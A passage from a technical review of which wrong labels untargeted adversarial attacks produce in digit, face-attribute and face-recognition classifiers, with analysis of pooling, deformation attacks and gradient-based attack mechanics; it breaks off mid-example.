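Nearly half of the attacked digits have lost their true label in the pictures generated for the first layer, and about three-quarters have lost it in those for the second. Zheng and colleagues attribute the small rise at the end to generators that only approximate the distribution of real digits.

Accuracy barely falls in the adversarially trained network, mainly because most of the attacks fail. A network of this design labels 89.33% of digits correctly under the same attack, almost the same as the last figure in the table. The pictures from failed attacks show the true digit at every layer, so these accuracy figures contain little information about how a successful attack proceeds.

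### Pooling and lost positions

Zheng and colleagues identify four layers as vulnerable: the first, second and fourth convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer. These account for about 94% of the total fall in the ordinary network and 93% in the adversarially trained one. The third convolutional layer is not in this group, but its fall in the ordinary network is only 0.9 points smaller than that of the first fully connected layer.

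They attribute the vulnerability to lost information. The second and fourth convolutional layers include max pooling over groups of four neighbouring values, which discards 75% of them. An attack can therefore change both the surviving value and the position it comes from. Under PGD-40, that position changed in 40.9% of cases at the first pooling layer and 18.1% at the second. These shifts are the study's most direct measurement of anything like strokes moving inside the network.

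It's unclear how many of the shifts matter. Most of a digit image is blank, where the four values in a pooling window are equal or nearly equal and almost any disturbance can change which one is largest. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many positions change under random noise of the same size, so the 40.9% could consist largely of changes in blank areas that have no effect on the label.

They tested whether pooling affects robustness. Average pooling replaces each group of four values with their mean, so every value contributes. In adversarially trained digit networks, switching to average pooling raised accuracy from 89.33% to 91.56% under PGD-40 and from 81.98% to 87.48% under a 100-step version. Accuracy under FGSM barely changed (95.62% and 95.72%). On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points across two network designs and four attacks.

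These experiments show that pooling influences how often attacks succeed. They don't include a matrix for the network with average pooling, so they can't show whether pooling influences which wrong labels appear. The distances that Burkard and Lagesse measured suggest that it may not. Larger max-pooling windows reduced the average distance to the wrong labels, but the distances varied about as much relative to that average. The standard deviation across pairs of digits was about 41% of the average with the smallest windows and 42% with the largest.

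### What the generator's training builds in

The progression from 0 to 6 is weaker evidence than it looks. The deep-layer pictures resemble the wrong digit partly because Zheng and colleagues trained the generators to match the classifier's output. When the network labels an attacked 0 as "6", the information term favours a picture that the network also labels "6". The low accuracy at the last layers is therefore largely a sign that this training worked.

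The first layer's output already determines the final label, because the rest of the network is a fixed calculation. A perfect generator could therefore work out the label from any layer and would draw a 6 even from the first layer's output. The gradual change must depend on how easily each generator and its compression network can extract the label, which plausibly becomes easier as the network's processing advances. But the 47.4-point fall at the first layer can't be read simply as the share of the damage done there, because a larger generator might have produced a larger fall. This is an inference from the experiment's design, and Zheng and colleagues don't discuss it.

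The shape of the wrong digit is more informative than its identity, because the objective doesn't require the 6 to reuse the original 0. But the digits in this dataset are centred and similar in size, so almost any 6 overlaps a good deal with almost any 0 by chance. A useful control would compare each generated 6 with the 0 it came from and with other 0s picked at random. More overlap with its own source would show that the picture preserves particular strokes. Zheng and colleagues judge the reuse by eye and offer it as a "possible reason" for the matrix.

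### Does the matrix fit?

A 3 shares as many pixels with an 8 as the 8 does with the 3, yet 38.0% of attacked 8s became 3s, while only 4.5% of attacked 3s became 8s. This contrast alone doesn't refute the shared-pixel explanation, because so many of the 3s became 5s.

Some groups of three digits are a better test. Suppose that each pair had a single overlap score and that a higher score always meant a larger share:

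- Attacked 1s became 8s more often than 2s (20.8% and 14.7%), so 1 and 8 would have to overlap more than 1 and 2.
- Attacked 8s became 2s more often than 1s (15.0% and 0.8%), so 2 and 8 would have to overlap more than 1 and 8.
- Attacked 2s became 1s more often than 8s (21.8% and 11.5%), so 1 and 2 would have to overlap more than 2 and 8.

These requirements contradict each other, and the differences are too large to be sampling error. So no symmetric score for pairs of digits, whether of shared pixels or general similarity, can reproduce the whole matrix under this simple rule.

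The shared-pixel explanation might still work if it isn't symmetric. The wrong label might depend on how much of the new digit the old one already contains. An 8 contains nearly all of a 3, so the attack only has to suppress some ink, whereas turning a 3 into an 8 requires new strokes on the left. The same reasoning fits the 6s, which became 5s far more often than 5s became 6s. But it fails for 1 and 7. A 7 contains most of a 1, yet only 12.5% of the 7s became 1s, while 33.0% of the 1s became 7s.

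The matrix is partly symmetric: across its ninety cells, the correlation between the share in one direction and the share in the other is 0.46, so pairs that are common in one direction tend to be common in both. In the FGSM matrix of Wei and colleagues, the correlation is only 0.11. This difference is hard to explain by strokes alone, because both studies used the same handwritten digits, and a 9 shares the same strokes with a 4 whichever network or attack is involved. Yet 47.5% of the 9s became 4s in one matrix and 4.6% in the other. Stroke reuse can be at most one of several influences, stronger for some combinations of network and attack than for others.

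### Attacks that can only move pixels

If moving strokes is the easy way to produce a wrong label, an attack restricted to movement should favour the same labels. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) introduced such an attack two years before InterpretGAN. The attack moves every point in the image slightly and redraws the image accordingly. The size of the deformation is the largest displacement, measured in pixels. The attack estimates the deformation needed to reach each wrong label, applies the smallest, and repeats until the label changes. A smoothing step makes neighbouring points move together.

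On two digit-classification networks, deformations of at most three pixels succeeded on 99.85% and 99.51% of the images, with average displacements of 1.20 and 1.08 pixels. Some results looked like stroke reuse. For example, the top of one deformed 4 curved slightly towards the shape of a 9.

Alaifari and colleagues also measured how much a single image of a 9 had to be deformed to reach each wrong label. The table lists these amounts beside the shares from the two matrices, ordered from the smallest deformation to the largest.

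| Wrong label for a 9 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformation needed (pixels) | 0.57 | 1.15 | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.43 | 2.22 | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.53 |
| Share under PGD-40 (%) | 47.5 | 16.2 | 11.3 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share under FGSM (%) | 4.6 | 21.2 | 1.3 | 33.9 | 19.6 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The PGD row fits fairly well. The label that requires the least deformation, 4, is also the most common, and 6, 0 and 1 require a lot and are rare. The clear exception is 8, which is the second most common wrong label but requires almost four times as much deformation as 4. Closing the lower loop of an 8 takes extra ink, which a brightness attack can add but a deformation has to stretch from elsewhere. The rank correlation between requiring less deformation and having a larger share of the wrong labels is 0.66 for PGD and 0.48 for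 FGSM. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.7 with nine labels.

This comparison is an inference across separate studies, and it is based on one handwritten 9. The amount of deformation needed to change the label also depends on the network that Alaifari and colleagues attacked. If a small deformation is enough to produce the label 4, that could mean that the strokes of a 9 need little movement to form a 4, or that this network's boundary between the two digits is unusually close to the image.

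Their adversarial training experiments tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against the other. Training against PGD also made the networks resist deformations. The success rate of deformations fell from 99.85% to 6.67% on the first network, and it fell to 20.35% on the second. Training against deformations did not protect against PGD, which still succeeded on 100% of images, while deformations succeeded on 54.16% and 45.07%. Brightness attacks such as PGD must therefore have ways of changing the label that this training doesn't block. If they worked mainly by imitating stroke movement, the training should have given at least some protection.

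Even attacks that only move pixels don't always reshape the digit. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) tested a related attack, which gives each pixel its own displacement, on digits and two sets of photographs. They found that it mostly shuffled pixels within small regions, particularly where colours change sharply, and that changing the weight on smoothness made no difference. Their explanation is that local shuffling is already enough to change the label, and nothing in the attack's objective refers to shape. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a smoother example, a 0 that a network classifies as a 2. Neighbouring pixels move in similar directions, and most of the movement is along the edge of the digit. However, movement at edges is not in itself evidence that the attack redraws the digit, because moving pixels within the blank background leaves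 the image unchanged.

### Redrawing a digit for human readers

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images of digits, reusing existing strokes, so that people would see a different digit. They did this without using the classifiers they later tested. For each image, they searched the training set for a similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. In the version that limits the number of changed pixels, they then tried changing only some groups of the differing pixels. They used an image-generating network to score the results and drop unneeded changes.

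One example turns a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Another starts with an 8 whose nearest neighbour is a 3. The version that limits the change at each pixel always pairs 1s with a 7 or a 4, because this gave more convincing results. These pairs agree closely with the PGD matrix, where 5 is the most common wrong label for 3s, 3 is the most common for 8s, and 7 and 4 are the two most common for 1s. This agreement is the best support for the shared-stroke explanation, though it covers only a few pairs.

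The same study also contains evidence against the shared-pixel explanation. Forty people judged the altered images, and with a budget that let each pixel change by up to 0.3, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 21 of the 100 images. Zheng and colleagues used the same budget, so their attacks had enough room to redraw some digits for human readers. But when Tramèr and colleagues gave the successfully redrawn images to an ordinary network, it chose the new digit in only 33% of cases. PGD with the same budget reduced this network's accuracy to 0%. PGD has an advantage because it follows the network's gradient, which the redrawing ignored. Still, the result suggests that drawing the strokes of another digit is far from the easiest way to change an ordinary network's label.

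*What made you do this?* (2018) offers a smaller piece of evidence. It looks for sets of pixels that are sufficient on their own for a network to assign a digit at least 70% probability. These sets changed drastically when an attack made the network classify a 9 as a 4. More of them might have stayed the same if the network had simply reused the evidence for a 9. But this is one image, and the sets for a 4 and a 9 would partly differ anyway.

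Stroke reuse may explain more in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) reports that an adversarially trained network can nearly memorize the digits' outlines, so attacks on it tend to leave a "shadow" of the target digit in the image. Zheng and colleagues printed a matrix only for their ordinary network. If strokes matter more after adversarial training, a matrix for their second network should follow stroke overlap more closely than the printed one does.

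### How to test the explanation

A proper test would need a measure of stroke reuse that doesn't depend on the network under attack. Tramèr and colleagues' alignment method could supply one. For each test image, researchers would find the closest example of every wrong digit and record how much ink must be added and how much removed. Keeping the two amounts separate would allow the measure to differ between turning an 8 into a 3 and turning a 3 into an 8.

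Another candidate is the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least movement of ink needed to turn one image into another. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) used it to limit the size of attacks in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, where a distance of 0.1 corresponds to moving 10% of the image's total brightness by one pixel. It captures likeness between digits reasonably well. In *Monge's Optimal Transport Distance for Image Classification* (2016), using this distance to compare new digits with 25 examples of each class gave 83.5% accuracy, better than Euclidean distance and two other measures. But its standard form requires both images to contain the same total amount of ink, so it can't distinguish adding strokes from removing them.

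With either measure, researchers would rank the nine wrong labels for each image from closest to farthest and check how often the attack produced the closest one. Always guessing the most common wrong label for each digit would be right for about 46% of the attacked images in the PGD matrix, averaged over the ten digits. A stroke measure would have to beat that to show that the strokes of individual images matter. The 23% of 3s that didn't become 5s would be especially useful, since the explanation predicts that their strokes lie closer to some other digit than to a 5.

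The same ranking should then predict the wrong labels across several networks and attacks. Digits that share strokes are likely to be close by other measures too, so the ranking also needs to predict the labels better than those measures do, including the distance to each decision boundary.

An experiment could separate the effect of shared pixels from that of movement. Researchers would shuffle the pixels of every image in the same fixed way and train a fully connected network, which ignores which pixels are neighbours, on the shuffled images. Two digits would still share as many pixels as before, but nudging a stroke sideways would no longer have any meaning. If the matrix matched that of a fully connected network trained on normal images, movement couldn't be the cause.

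No published study appears to have compared stroke reuse with the wrong labels across all ninety pairs. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) provides part of what this comparison needs. It made targeted attacks on digits by changing values inside an image-generating network, and measured the results by both Euclidean and Wasserstein distance. However, its table gives averages over 90 images, so it doesn't show which pairs needed only small changes.

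In *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) came closer in one respect, because they ran both brightness attacks and deformations on networks that read photographed house numbers. They measured the mutual information between the true digit and the label after the attack. It stayed above zero even when accuracy fell to zero, because the wrong label still depended partly on the true digit. For example, the networks mislabelled 5s as 2s more often than as 1s or 7s. They saw similar trends under deformations. But two attacks can produce equally predictable wrong labels even if they cause 5s to be mislabelled as different digits, so the test would still need the full matrix for each attack.

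## Wrong labels in face classifiers

Zheng and colleagues also attacked a network that classifies photographs of faces as male or female. Since each picture has only one possible wrong label, the experiment can show which features change during an attack, but not which wrong labels an attack tends to produce for each class.

The classifier was VGG16, a standard design with five blocks of convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. Zheng and colleagues trained it on CelebFaces for seven epochs and attacked it with PGD-20 with a budget of 2/255. They then used their method, InterpretGAN, to turn the output of each block and each fully connected layer into a picture.

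The attacks tended to change local features such as the eyes, nose, mouth and beard in the pictures from shallower layers, and hair and background in those from deeper layers. In one example, a woman's eyes and nose changed first, then a beard appeared, and later her long blond hair became short and black. In another, the eyes, lips and make-up changed early, and the hair grew longer in the fourth and fifth blocks.

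Some of the later changes may come from the generator rather than the attack. Even without an attack, a woman's hat gradually turned into hair, and a microphone in front of a man's face vanished within the first two blocks. Zheng and colleagues explain this as the network dropping details that don't matter for gender. The generator then has to fill the gap with something realistic that fits the classifier's label. Short black hair is a plausible filling for a face labelled "male", even if the attack didn't change how the network represents hair. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often each feature changed, or give layer-by-layer accuracy figures like those for digits.

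*The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) describes similar changes in a different attack on a CelebFaces gender classifier. The attack searched a face generator's outputs for two nearly identical faces that the classifier labeled differently. The two faces often differed only by small changes to facial hair or slightly wider eyes. But the attack could only use images the generator could produce, so the differences were bound to look like facial features.

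### Whether one label flips more easily

Even with only two labels, researchers could compare the share of women's pictures misclassified as "male" with the share of men's pictures misclassified as "female" under the same perturbation budget. They could also compare the smallest perturbation needed in each direction. Zheng and colleagues report neither comparison.

*Facial Attributes* (Rozsa, Günther and colleagues, 2018), the most detailed study of two-label face classifiers, doesn't settle the question either. The researchers trained and attacked 40 networks, one for each CelebFaces attribute, such as "Young", "Goatee" and "Wearing Hat". They also attacked a single network that predicts all 40. Each attribute gets a score, fᵢ(x), which is positive if the network detects the attribute and negative if it doesn't. The attack alters the image in the direction that brings the chosen score towards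 zero, until the sign changes. The change counted only if the altered image stayed very similar to the original on a scale designed to match human perception.

The 1,000 images and 40 attributes gave 40,000 decisions to attack. The many-step version of the attack flipped 59.7% of the correct decisions on the separate networks and 73.8% on the combined one. It flipped a larger share of the wrong decisions, 75.3% and 94.6% respectively. Success varied greatly by attribute. On the separate networks, the attacks could flip "Big Nose" or "Young" for most images, but never "Wavy Hair" or "Wearing Necklace".

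An attribute that an attack never flips isn't necessarily robust. When Rozsa and colleagues removed the similarity requirement, the same attack flipped only 65.7% of the correct decisions on the separate networks. An attacker with no limit could replace the picture with one of a different person, so many of these failures must reflect the attack's weakness.

Rozsa and colleagues separate correct decisions from wrong ones, but they do not separate flips that add an attribute from flips that remove it. Most of the attributes are unbalanced. Always guessing the more common answer is wrong only 19.96% of the time on average, so about four in five faces share the same label for a typical attribute. The overall flip rate therefore mostly describes attacks in one direction. No study appears to have published separate flip rates for the two directions for these attributes.

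Differences in who appears under each label can also affect a comparison of directions. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives an example from UTKFace, another face dataset, in which a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5 could change the predicted label for a Black woman's picture but not for a White man's. The example covers only those two pictures.

### Attributes that change together

An attack on one attribute in the combined network can also change others, so the results partly substitute for a misclassification matrix. Attacks on "Goatee", "Mustache" or "Sideburns" also flipped "No Beard" more than 70% of the time, but attacks on "No Beard" flipped those three much less often. Attacks on "Chubby", "Double Chin", "Receding Hairline", "Young" or "Blurry" also changed "Attractive" more than half the time. Attacks on other attributes never affected "Bald", "Pale Skin" or "Wearing Hat".

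These extra changes are side effects. Written out, the loss that the attack reduces is

½ Σⱼ (fⱼ(x) − tⱼ)²

where the target tⱼ is zero for the chosen attribute and the network's current score for every other. At the original image, every term except the chosen attribute's is zero, so the gradient is just fᵢ(x)∇fᵢ(x). The first step therefore pushes on one attribute alone, and any others that change must depend on some of the same pixels in a similar way.

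The meaning of the labels can explain much of the one-way pattern for beards. Most CelebFaces pictures show no goatee, so most attacks on "Goatee" add one, and a face with a goatee has a beard. Most attacks on "No Beard" also add a beard, but it needn't be a goatee. The link was weaker between the separate networks, where 26% of the images altered to flip "Goatee" also flipped the network for "No Beard". Since those networks share no layers, some of the link must come from the data or the common design.

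### Naming a person and comparing two faces

Face recognition has many possible wrong labels, but not every system outputs a label. *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing these systems, separates closed-set from open-set recognition. A closed-set system is an ordinary classifier whose classes are a fixed list of people, so researchers can tabulate its errors as they do for digit classifiers. An open-set system turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares embeddings by distance.

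If the task is only to decide whether two pictures show the same person, an untargeted attack needs no destination. In the notation of *DiffProtect* (2023), h(x) is the embedding, D the distance and τ the threshold for a match. The attack succeeds when

D(h(x), h(x′)) > τ

which means only that the altered face no longer matches the original. It may match nobody else. It may also match many people, as Amada, Liew and colleagues (2021) showed in *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition*. They altered single images so that one network matched them to almost all the people tested (99%), including people whose pictures they hadn't used to make the attack.

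An open-set system can still name one person if it searches a gallery of known faces and returns the closest match. The wrong label then depends partly on who is in the gallery, so adding one person can change whom an attacked face is mistaken for, even though the network and the image stay the same.

### Whom an attacked face is taken for

Papers on face recognition often treat the wrong identity as unpredictable. *FACESEC* describes the aim of an untargeted attack as being mistaken for "another arbitrary face", and *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) describes the output as "a random identity". These descriptions define the attack and don't measure which identities classifiers assign to attacked faces.

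Most experiments that could have shown which wrong identities these attacks produce don't report them. Alparslan, Alparslan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks in Facial Recognition Domain*, attacked a classifier for 38 people, using one test picture of each. Their strongest attack changed neighbouring pixels by 120 to 150 brightness levels out of 255, alternately adding and subtracting. The classifier misidentified 31 of the 38 faces, but the paper gives only the error rate and the loss of confidence in the right answer. With one picture per person, even a full table of the wrong labels would have shown at most one error for each.

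*Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (2023) gives the names and pictures of the people that some faces were mistaken for after sticker attacks, but only as examples. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) comes closer to measuring which wrong person is chosen. Its system identifies a face by a vote among the most similar stored faces. After untargeted attacks, the altered faces were closer on average to the centre of the assigned person's pictures than after targeted attacks. A possible explanation is that untargeted attacks move a face to a nearby person, while targeted attacks stop at the edge of a distant person's region. However, the distance to the assigned person after an attack doesn't show whether that person was the nearest wrong one beforehand.

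*Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems* (Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports targeted attacks on FaceNet, a widely used embedding network. For every race and sex studied, at least 62.9% of the altered faces were still closest to the original person. The paper doesn't report how many of the remaining faces were closest to the intended target and how many were closest to a third person.

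A proper count would need several pictures of each person, because the same perturbation may not work on every picture. *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020) tested impersonation among 100 people from the VGG-Face dataset. The success rate fell steadily as a single perturbation had to work on more pictures of the attacker. In one example, the perturbation's size rose from 1.75 for one picture to 3.60 for two and 7.89 for three.

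### Sex, race and the wrong identity

If attacks tend to change a face's label to a nearby person, that person should often be of the same sex and race, because face recognition networks place people of the same group close together. *Face-Off* (2020) reports this for every network used to build its attacks, but stresses that the observations aren't conclusive. Rosenberg and colleagues found clusters by race and sex in FaceNet, which isn't trained on race or sex labels. The clusters also affect ordinary recognition. When the threshold was set to accept at most 0.1% of pairs of different people, who could be of either sex, FaceNet recognized 94.4% of matching pairs of women's pictures. The figure fell to 85.2% when the different people were all women.

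The only direct figure for untargeted attacks comes from Rosenberg and colleagues, who attacked faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset of 5,749 people, and ran a separate race classifier on the altered pictures. The predicted race changed for only 8% of the people. This is weak evidence about whom a recognition system would name, because the attack was designed to fool recognition networks, not the race classifier, and it barely altered the pictures. The race classifier may therefore still have classified the original face correctly.

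Even a direct count of same-race errors would need a baseline. If 80% of a gallery is White, matching a White person's face to someone else at random will pick another White person 80% of the time. A study would have to show that attacks produce same-race matches more often than that.

Targeted attacks give stronger evidence that group boundaries matter. Rosenberg and colleagues tested 28,700 pairs of people and found that impersonating someone of another race or sex required a larger perturbation. The difference was statistically significant for men, women, Asian people and White people. With so many pairs, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and Rosenberg and colleagues show its size only in charts.

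They also repeated the test after changing the clusters. A training procedure meant to make people equally hard to attack produced weaker clusters, and the extra difficulty of changing a face's label to someone in another group remained significant only for White people. Balancing the training data by race or sex left the clusters clearly separated, and the extra difficulty remained significant for men, women and White people. This fits the idea that clustering makes some wrong labels harder to reach. But the first procedure also made the network less accurate. It identified only 55.2% of unaltered faces in one group, while the reference network identified at least 95.4% in every group.

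*Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022) studied a goal closer to an untargeted attack. The attacker wanted to match anyone in a gallery of 40 or 50 people, using features such as make-up, scars or a moustache. In sets of 20 attacks, more succeeded when someone in the gallery shared the attacker's gender and ethnicity. The researchers counted the successful attacks and the number of different victims, but those totals don't show that the victim was usually the person who shared both.

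*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports a newer, partly contrary result from targeted attacks among ten celebrities. Men were easier targets whether the original picture showed a man or a woman, so a woman's picture was easier to pass off as a man than as another woman. The lowest success rate, 23%, was for passing men off as women. With only four women and six men, one or two unusual faces could produce this pattern.

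### People who attract many inputs

Face classifiers can assign far more inputs to some identities than to others, at least under an unusual attack. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, started with a public face network and retrained only its last layer to recognize between 5 and 20 new people. They then built images that strongly activated one of the 4,096 values feeding that layer and kept the rest near zero. If value i has size a, the logit for person k is about Wₖᵢ · a, where Wₖᵢ is the weight connecting value i to person k. The network therefore labels the image as the person with the largest weight for that value, whatever the picture looks like.

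Rezaei and Liu counted how many images it took before every person had been predicted at least once with over 99% confidence. If each confident prediction were equally likely to be any of n people, the expected number of images would be n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), divided by the share of images that get a confident prediction. The second column below gives this estimate, using the shares from the networks with equal numbers of training pictures.

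| People | Images expected if spread evenly | Measured, equal training pictures | Measured, unequal training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 48 | 63 |
| 10 | 35 | 150 | 265 |
| 15 | 61 | 323 | 451 |
| 20 | 91 | 413 | 2,836 |

The measured numbers are well above the estimate even with equal training pictures, so some people were much harder to reach than others. Unequal numbers of pictures made the differences larger. Among the 20 people, George W. Bush had 530 pictures and Alejandro Toledo had 39. Rezaei and Liu found that people with more training pictures had slightly larger weights on average and attracted more of the images. The results for 20 people come from one network per column, while the other results are averages over 50 networks.

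These images don't start from a photograph of someone the network knows, so there is no source class. They also depend on extreme values inside the network. Rezaei and Liu aimed for 1,000, while the largest value they saw for a normal face was 47.22. When they aimed for 50, almost no images worked. An ordinary untargeted attack makes much smaller changes, and no one appears to have measured whether it mislabels many people as the same few identities.

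### Facial expressions

A misclassification matrix would suit expression classifiers well because they have only a handful of labels. *FIELDS* (2025) includes matrices for unaltered faces, in which most errors are between related emotions, such as fear and surprise or anger and disgust. Happy faces were rarely mistaken for negative emotions. No such matrix appears to have been published for attacked faces, so it is unknown whether attacks produce the same confusions.

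## How the gradient and the nearest boundary select a wrong class

An untargeted attack doesn't specify a wrong label, so the label it produces depends on the classifier, the image and how the attack perturbs it. For a linear classifier, one can calculate the wrong label exactly.

Each logit of a linear classifier is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ, where wⱼ is the list of weights for class j. Let y be the true class, mⱼ = z_y − zⱼ the margin against wrong class j, and dⱼ = wⱼ − w_y the difference between the two lists of weights. A perturbation δ changes the margin to mⱼ − dⱼ·δ, so class j draws level with the true class when dⱼ·δ = mⱼ. The smallest δ that achieves this depends on the norm:

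- **Euclidean norm.** The most efficient perturbation points along dⱼ, and the distance to the boundary is mⱼ / ‖dⱼ‖₂, where ‖dⱼ‖₂ is the Euclidean norm of dⱼ.
- **Maximum norm.** Changing every pixel by ε costs no more than changing one, so the most efficient perturbation moves each pixel by ε in the direction that favours class j. This lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of dⱼ, written ‖dⱼ‖₁, so the distance is mⱼ / ‖dⱼ‖₁.

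*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives the general rule for the distance to the boundary with each wrong class. When the perturbation is measured in the p-norm, this distance is the margin divided by the q-norm of the weight difference, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The smallest perturbation that changes the label produces the wrong class with the smallest distance.

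The class with the nearest boundary can differ from the runner-up. The runner-up has the smallest margin, but a class with a larger margin can be nearer if its weight difference has a larger norm. In the toy classifier from the first section, the margins were 2 against "5" and 3 against "8". If the weight differences had Euclidean norms of 1 and 2, the distances would be 2 and 1.5, so the nearest wrong label would be "8".

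Changing the norm can also change which wrong class is nearest. Suppose two wrong classes have the same margin and the same Euclidean distance, but the first class's weights differ from the correct class's at a single pixel, while the second's differ by equal amounts at all 784 pixels of a digit. In the maximum norm, the second boundary is 28 times closer than the first (the square root of 784). The Euclidean distances that Burkard and Lagesse measured therefore can't be used directly to predict the labels in the PGD matrix, which comes from a maximum-norm attack.

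Both formulas also assume that every pixel value can increase or decrease without limit. Blank pixels in a digit image are already at 0 and can't go lower, so some boundaries are farther away than the formulas imply. Hein and Andriushchenko treat this case separately.

### DeepFool's choice of boundary

A network's logits aren't linear in the pixels, but they are often close to linear over a small change. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used this to turn the distance formula into an attack:

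1. For every wrong class, compute the margin and the gradient of that class's logit minus the gradient of the original class's logit. The gradient difference takes the place of dⱼ.
2. Divide each margin by the norm of its gradient difference, and choose the class with the smallest result.
3. Move the image just far enough to reach the estimated boundary of that class.
4. If the label hasn't changed, repeat from the new image.

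The attack finally enlarges the perturbation by 2% to push the image over the boundary. It recalculates all the distances at each round, so the class it moves toward can change. A maximum-norm version divides by the sum of absolute values instead and changes every pixel by the same amount.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. On a LeNet digit network, its perturbations averaged 20% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 25% for an earlier optimization method. FGSM needed perturbations of 100% to fool the network on nine images in ten, but this measure puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it changes every pixel by the same amount and isn't designed to keep Euclidean distance small. The result suggests that DeepFool finds close boundaries, though they may not be the closest.

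Two earlier experiments support the linear approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues increased the size of an FGSM step on one image of a 4, and each logit traced a few nearly straight segments. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, along straight lines from 1,000 digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs to their attacked versions. However, even when a logit is nearly linear along a path that an attack has already found, the gradients at the starting image can still rank the other boundaries wrongly.

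Hein and Andriushchenko use a stricter method to calculate a distance within which no attack can reach class j. They divide the margin against class j by the largest gradient difference in the surrounding region, because the margin can't shrink faster than that difference allows. If an attack reached one class at a shorter distance than this limit for every other class, that class would have to have the nearest boundary. They derived the limits for networks with one hidden layer, and the computation required grows rapidly with more layers.

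The distance to different wrong labels can vary a lot. When Carlini and Wagner attacked images of digits with every wrong label as the target, the average Euclidean change was 1.94 for the easiest label, 3.47 for a randomly chosen one, and 6.03 for the hardest.

### Why likely wrong classes pull hardest

FGSM and the usual form of PGD don't calculate distances to boundaries. They follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which in terms of the logits is

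L = −z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Raising a wrong logit zⱼ slightly increases this loss at the rate pⱼ, the probability of class j. Raising the true logit changes it at the rate p_y − 1, which is negative. Multiplying each rate by the weights of its class gives the gradient with respect to the image:

∇ₓL = Σ_{j≠y} pⱼwⱼ − (1 − p_y)w_y

The probabilities sum to 1, so 1 − p_y is the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities. The true class's weights can therefore go inside the sum:

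∇ₓL = Σ_{j≠y} pⱼ(wⱼ − w_y)

For a network, the gradient of each logit replaces the weights for that class. Each wrong class pulls the image towards its own boundary in proportion to its probability, so the pulls of wrong classes i and j are weighted in the ratio exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). In the toy classifier, "5" is one logit ahead of "8", so its pull is weighted about 2.7 times as heavily. A class five logits behind the runner-up gets less than 1% of the runner-up's weighting.

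Hou and colleagues use a similar derivation to argue that untargeted attacks are in effect targeted. They treat the last layer as a linear classifier on the features computed by the earlier layers, and each class's weights as its "prototype". A wrong class gets a high probability if its prototype points in nearly the same direction as the image's features. If one such class has nearly all the probability not assigned to the true class, the attack moves the image toward that class almost as if the attacker had chosen it. The argument also requires the prototypes to have similar lengths. In each of three networks trained on CIFAR-10, the longest was at most about 7% longer than the shortest.

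Their Lemma 1, however, gives the gradient as Σ pⱼwⱼ, without the −w_y term. The proof removes that term by assuming a perfect classifier with p_y = 1, but then every other probability would be 0 and the whole gradient would vanish. In any real case, the omitted term has as much total weight as the remaining terms.

The main argument still holds after the correction, because the most likely wrong classes still have the largest coefficients. When one wrong class k dominates, the gradient is pₖ(wₖ − w_y), which is the direction a targeted attack toward k would take. But the correction changes the direction most for similar classes. Suppose the last layer uses two features, fur and snout length, with weights of (5, −1) for "cat" and (5, 1) for "dog". Under the lemma, an attack on a cat image would mostly increase fur, which raises both logits equally. The full gradient has the direction (0,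 2), so the attack changes only snout length, the feature that separates the two classes.

Prototypes of similar length can still have weight differences of different sizes, depending on the angle between them. Two prototypes of length 1.1 differ by 1.56 if they are at right angles, but by only 1.1 if the angle is 60 degrees. A wrong class's similarity to the true class can therefore raise its probability while shortening the difference vector, which the gradient multiplies by that probability. The gradient only gives the direction of the next step, so the label also depends on how far the attack goes.

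### One image with three possible wrong labels

In a small example, a linear classifier has four input pixels, a true class and three wrong classes, and every pixel's value can change freely.

| Wrong class | Weight difference from the true class | Margin | Euclidean distance | Maximum-norm distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3/3 = **1** | 3/3 = 1 |
| B | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3/2 = 1.5 | 3/4 = **0.75** |
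| C | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 7 | 7/4 = 1.75 | 7/8 = 0.875 |

The smallest Euclidean perturbation produces class A, and the smallest maximum-norm perturbation produces class B. A and B tie as runner-up at about 4.5% probability each, while C has less than 0.1%.

Every entry in the gradient is positive, so FGSM raises all four pixels by ε. The next table shows each wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit after that step. A positive number means the wrong class now has the higher logit.

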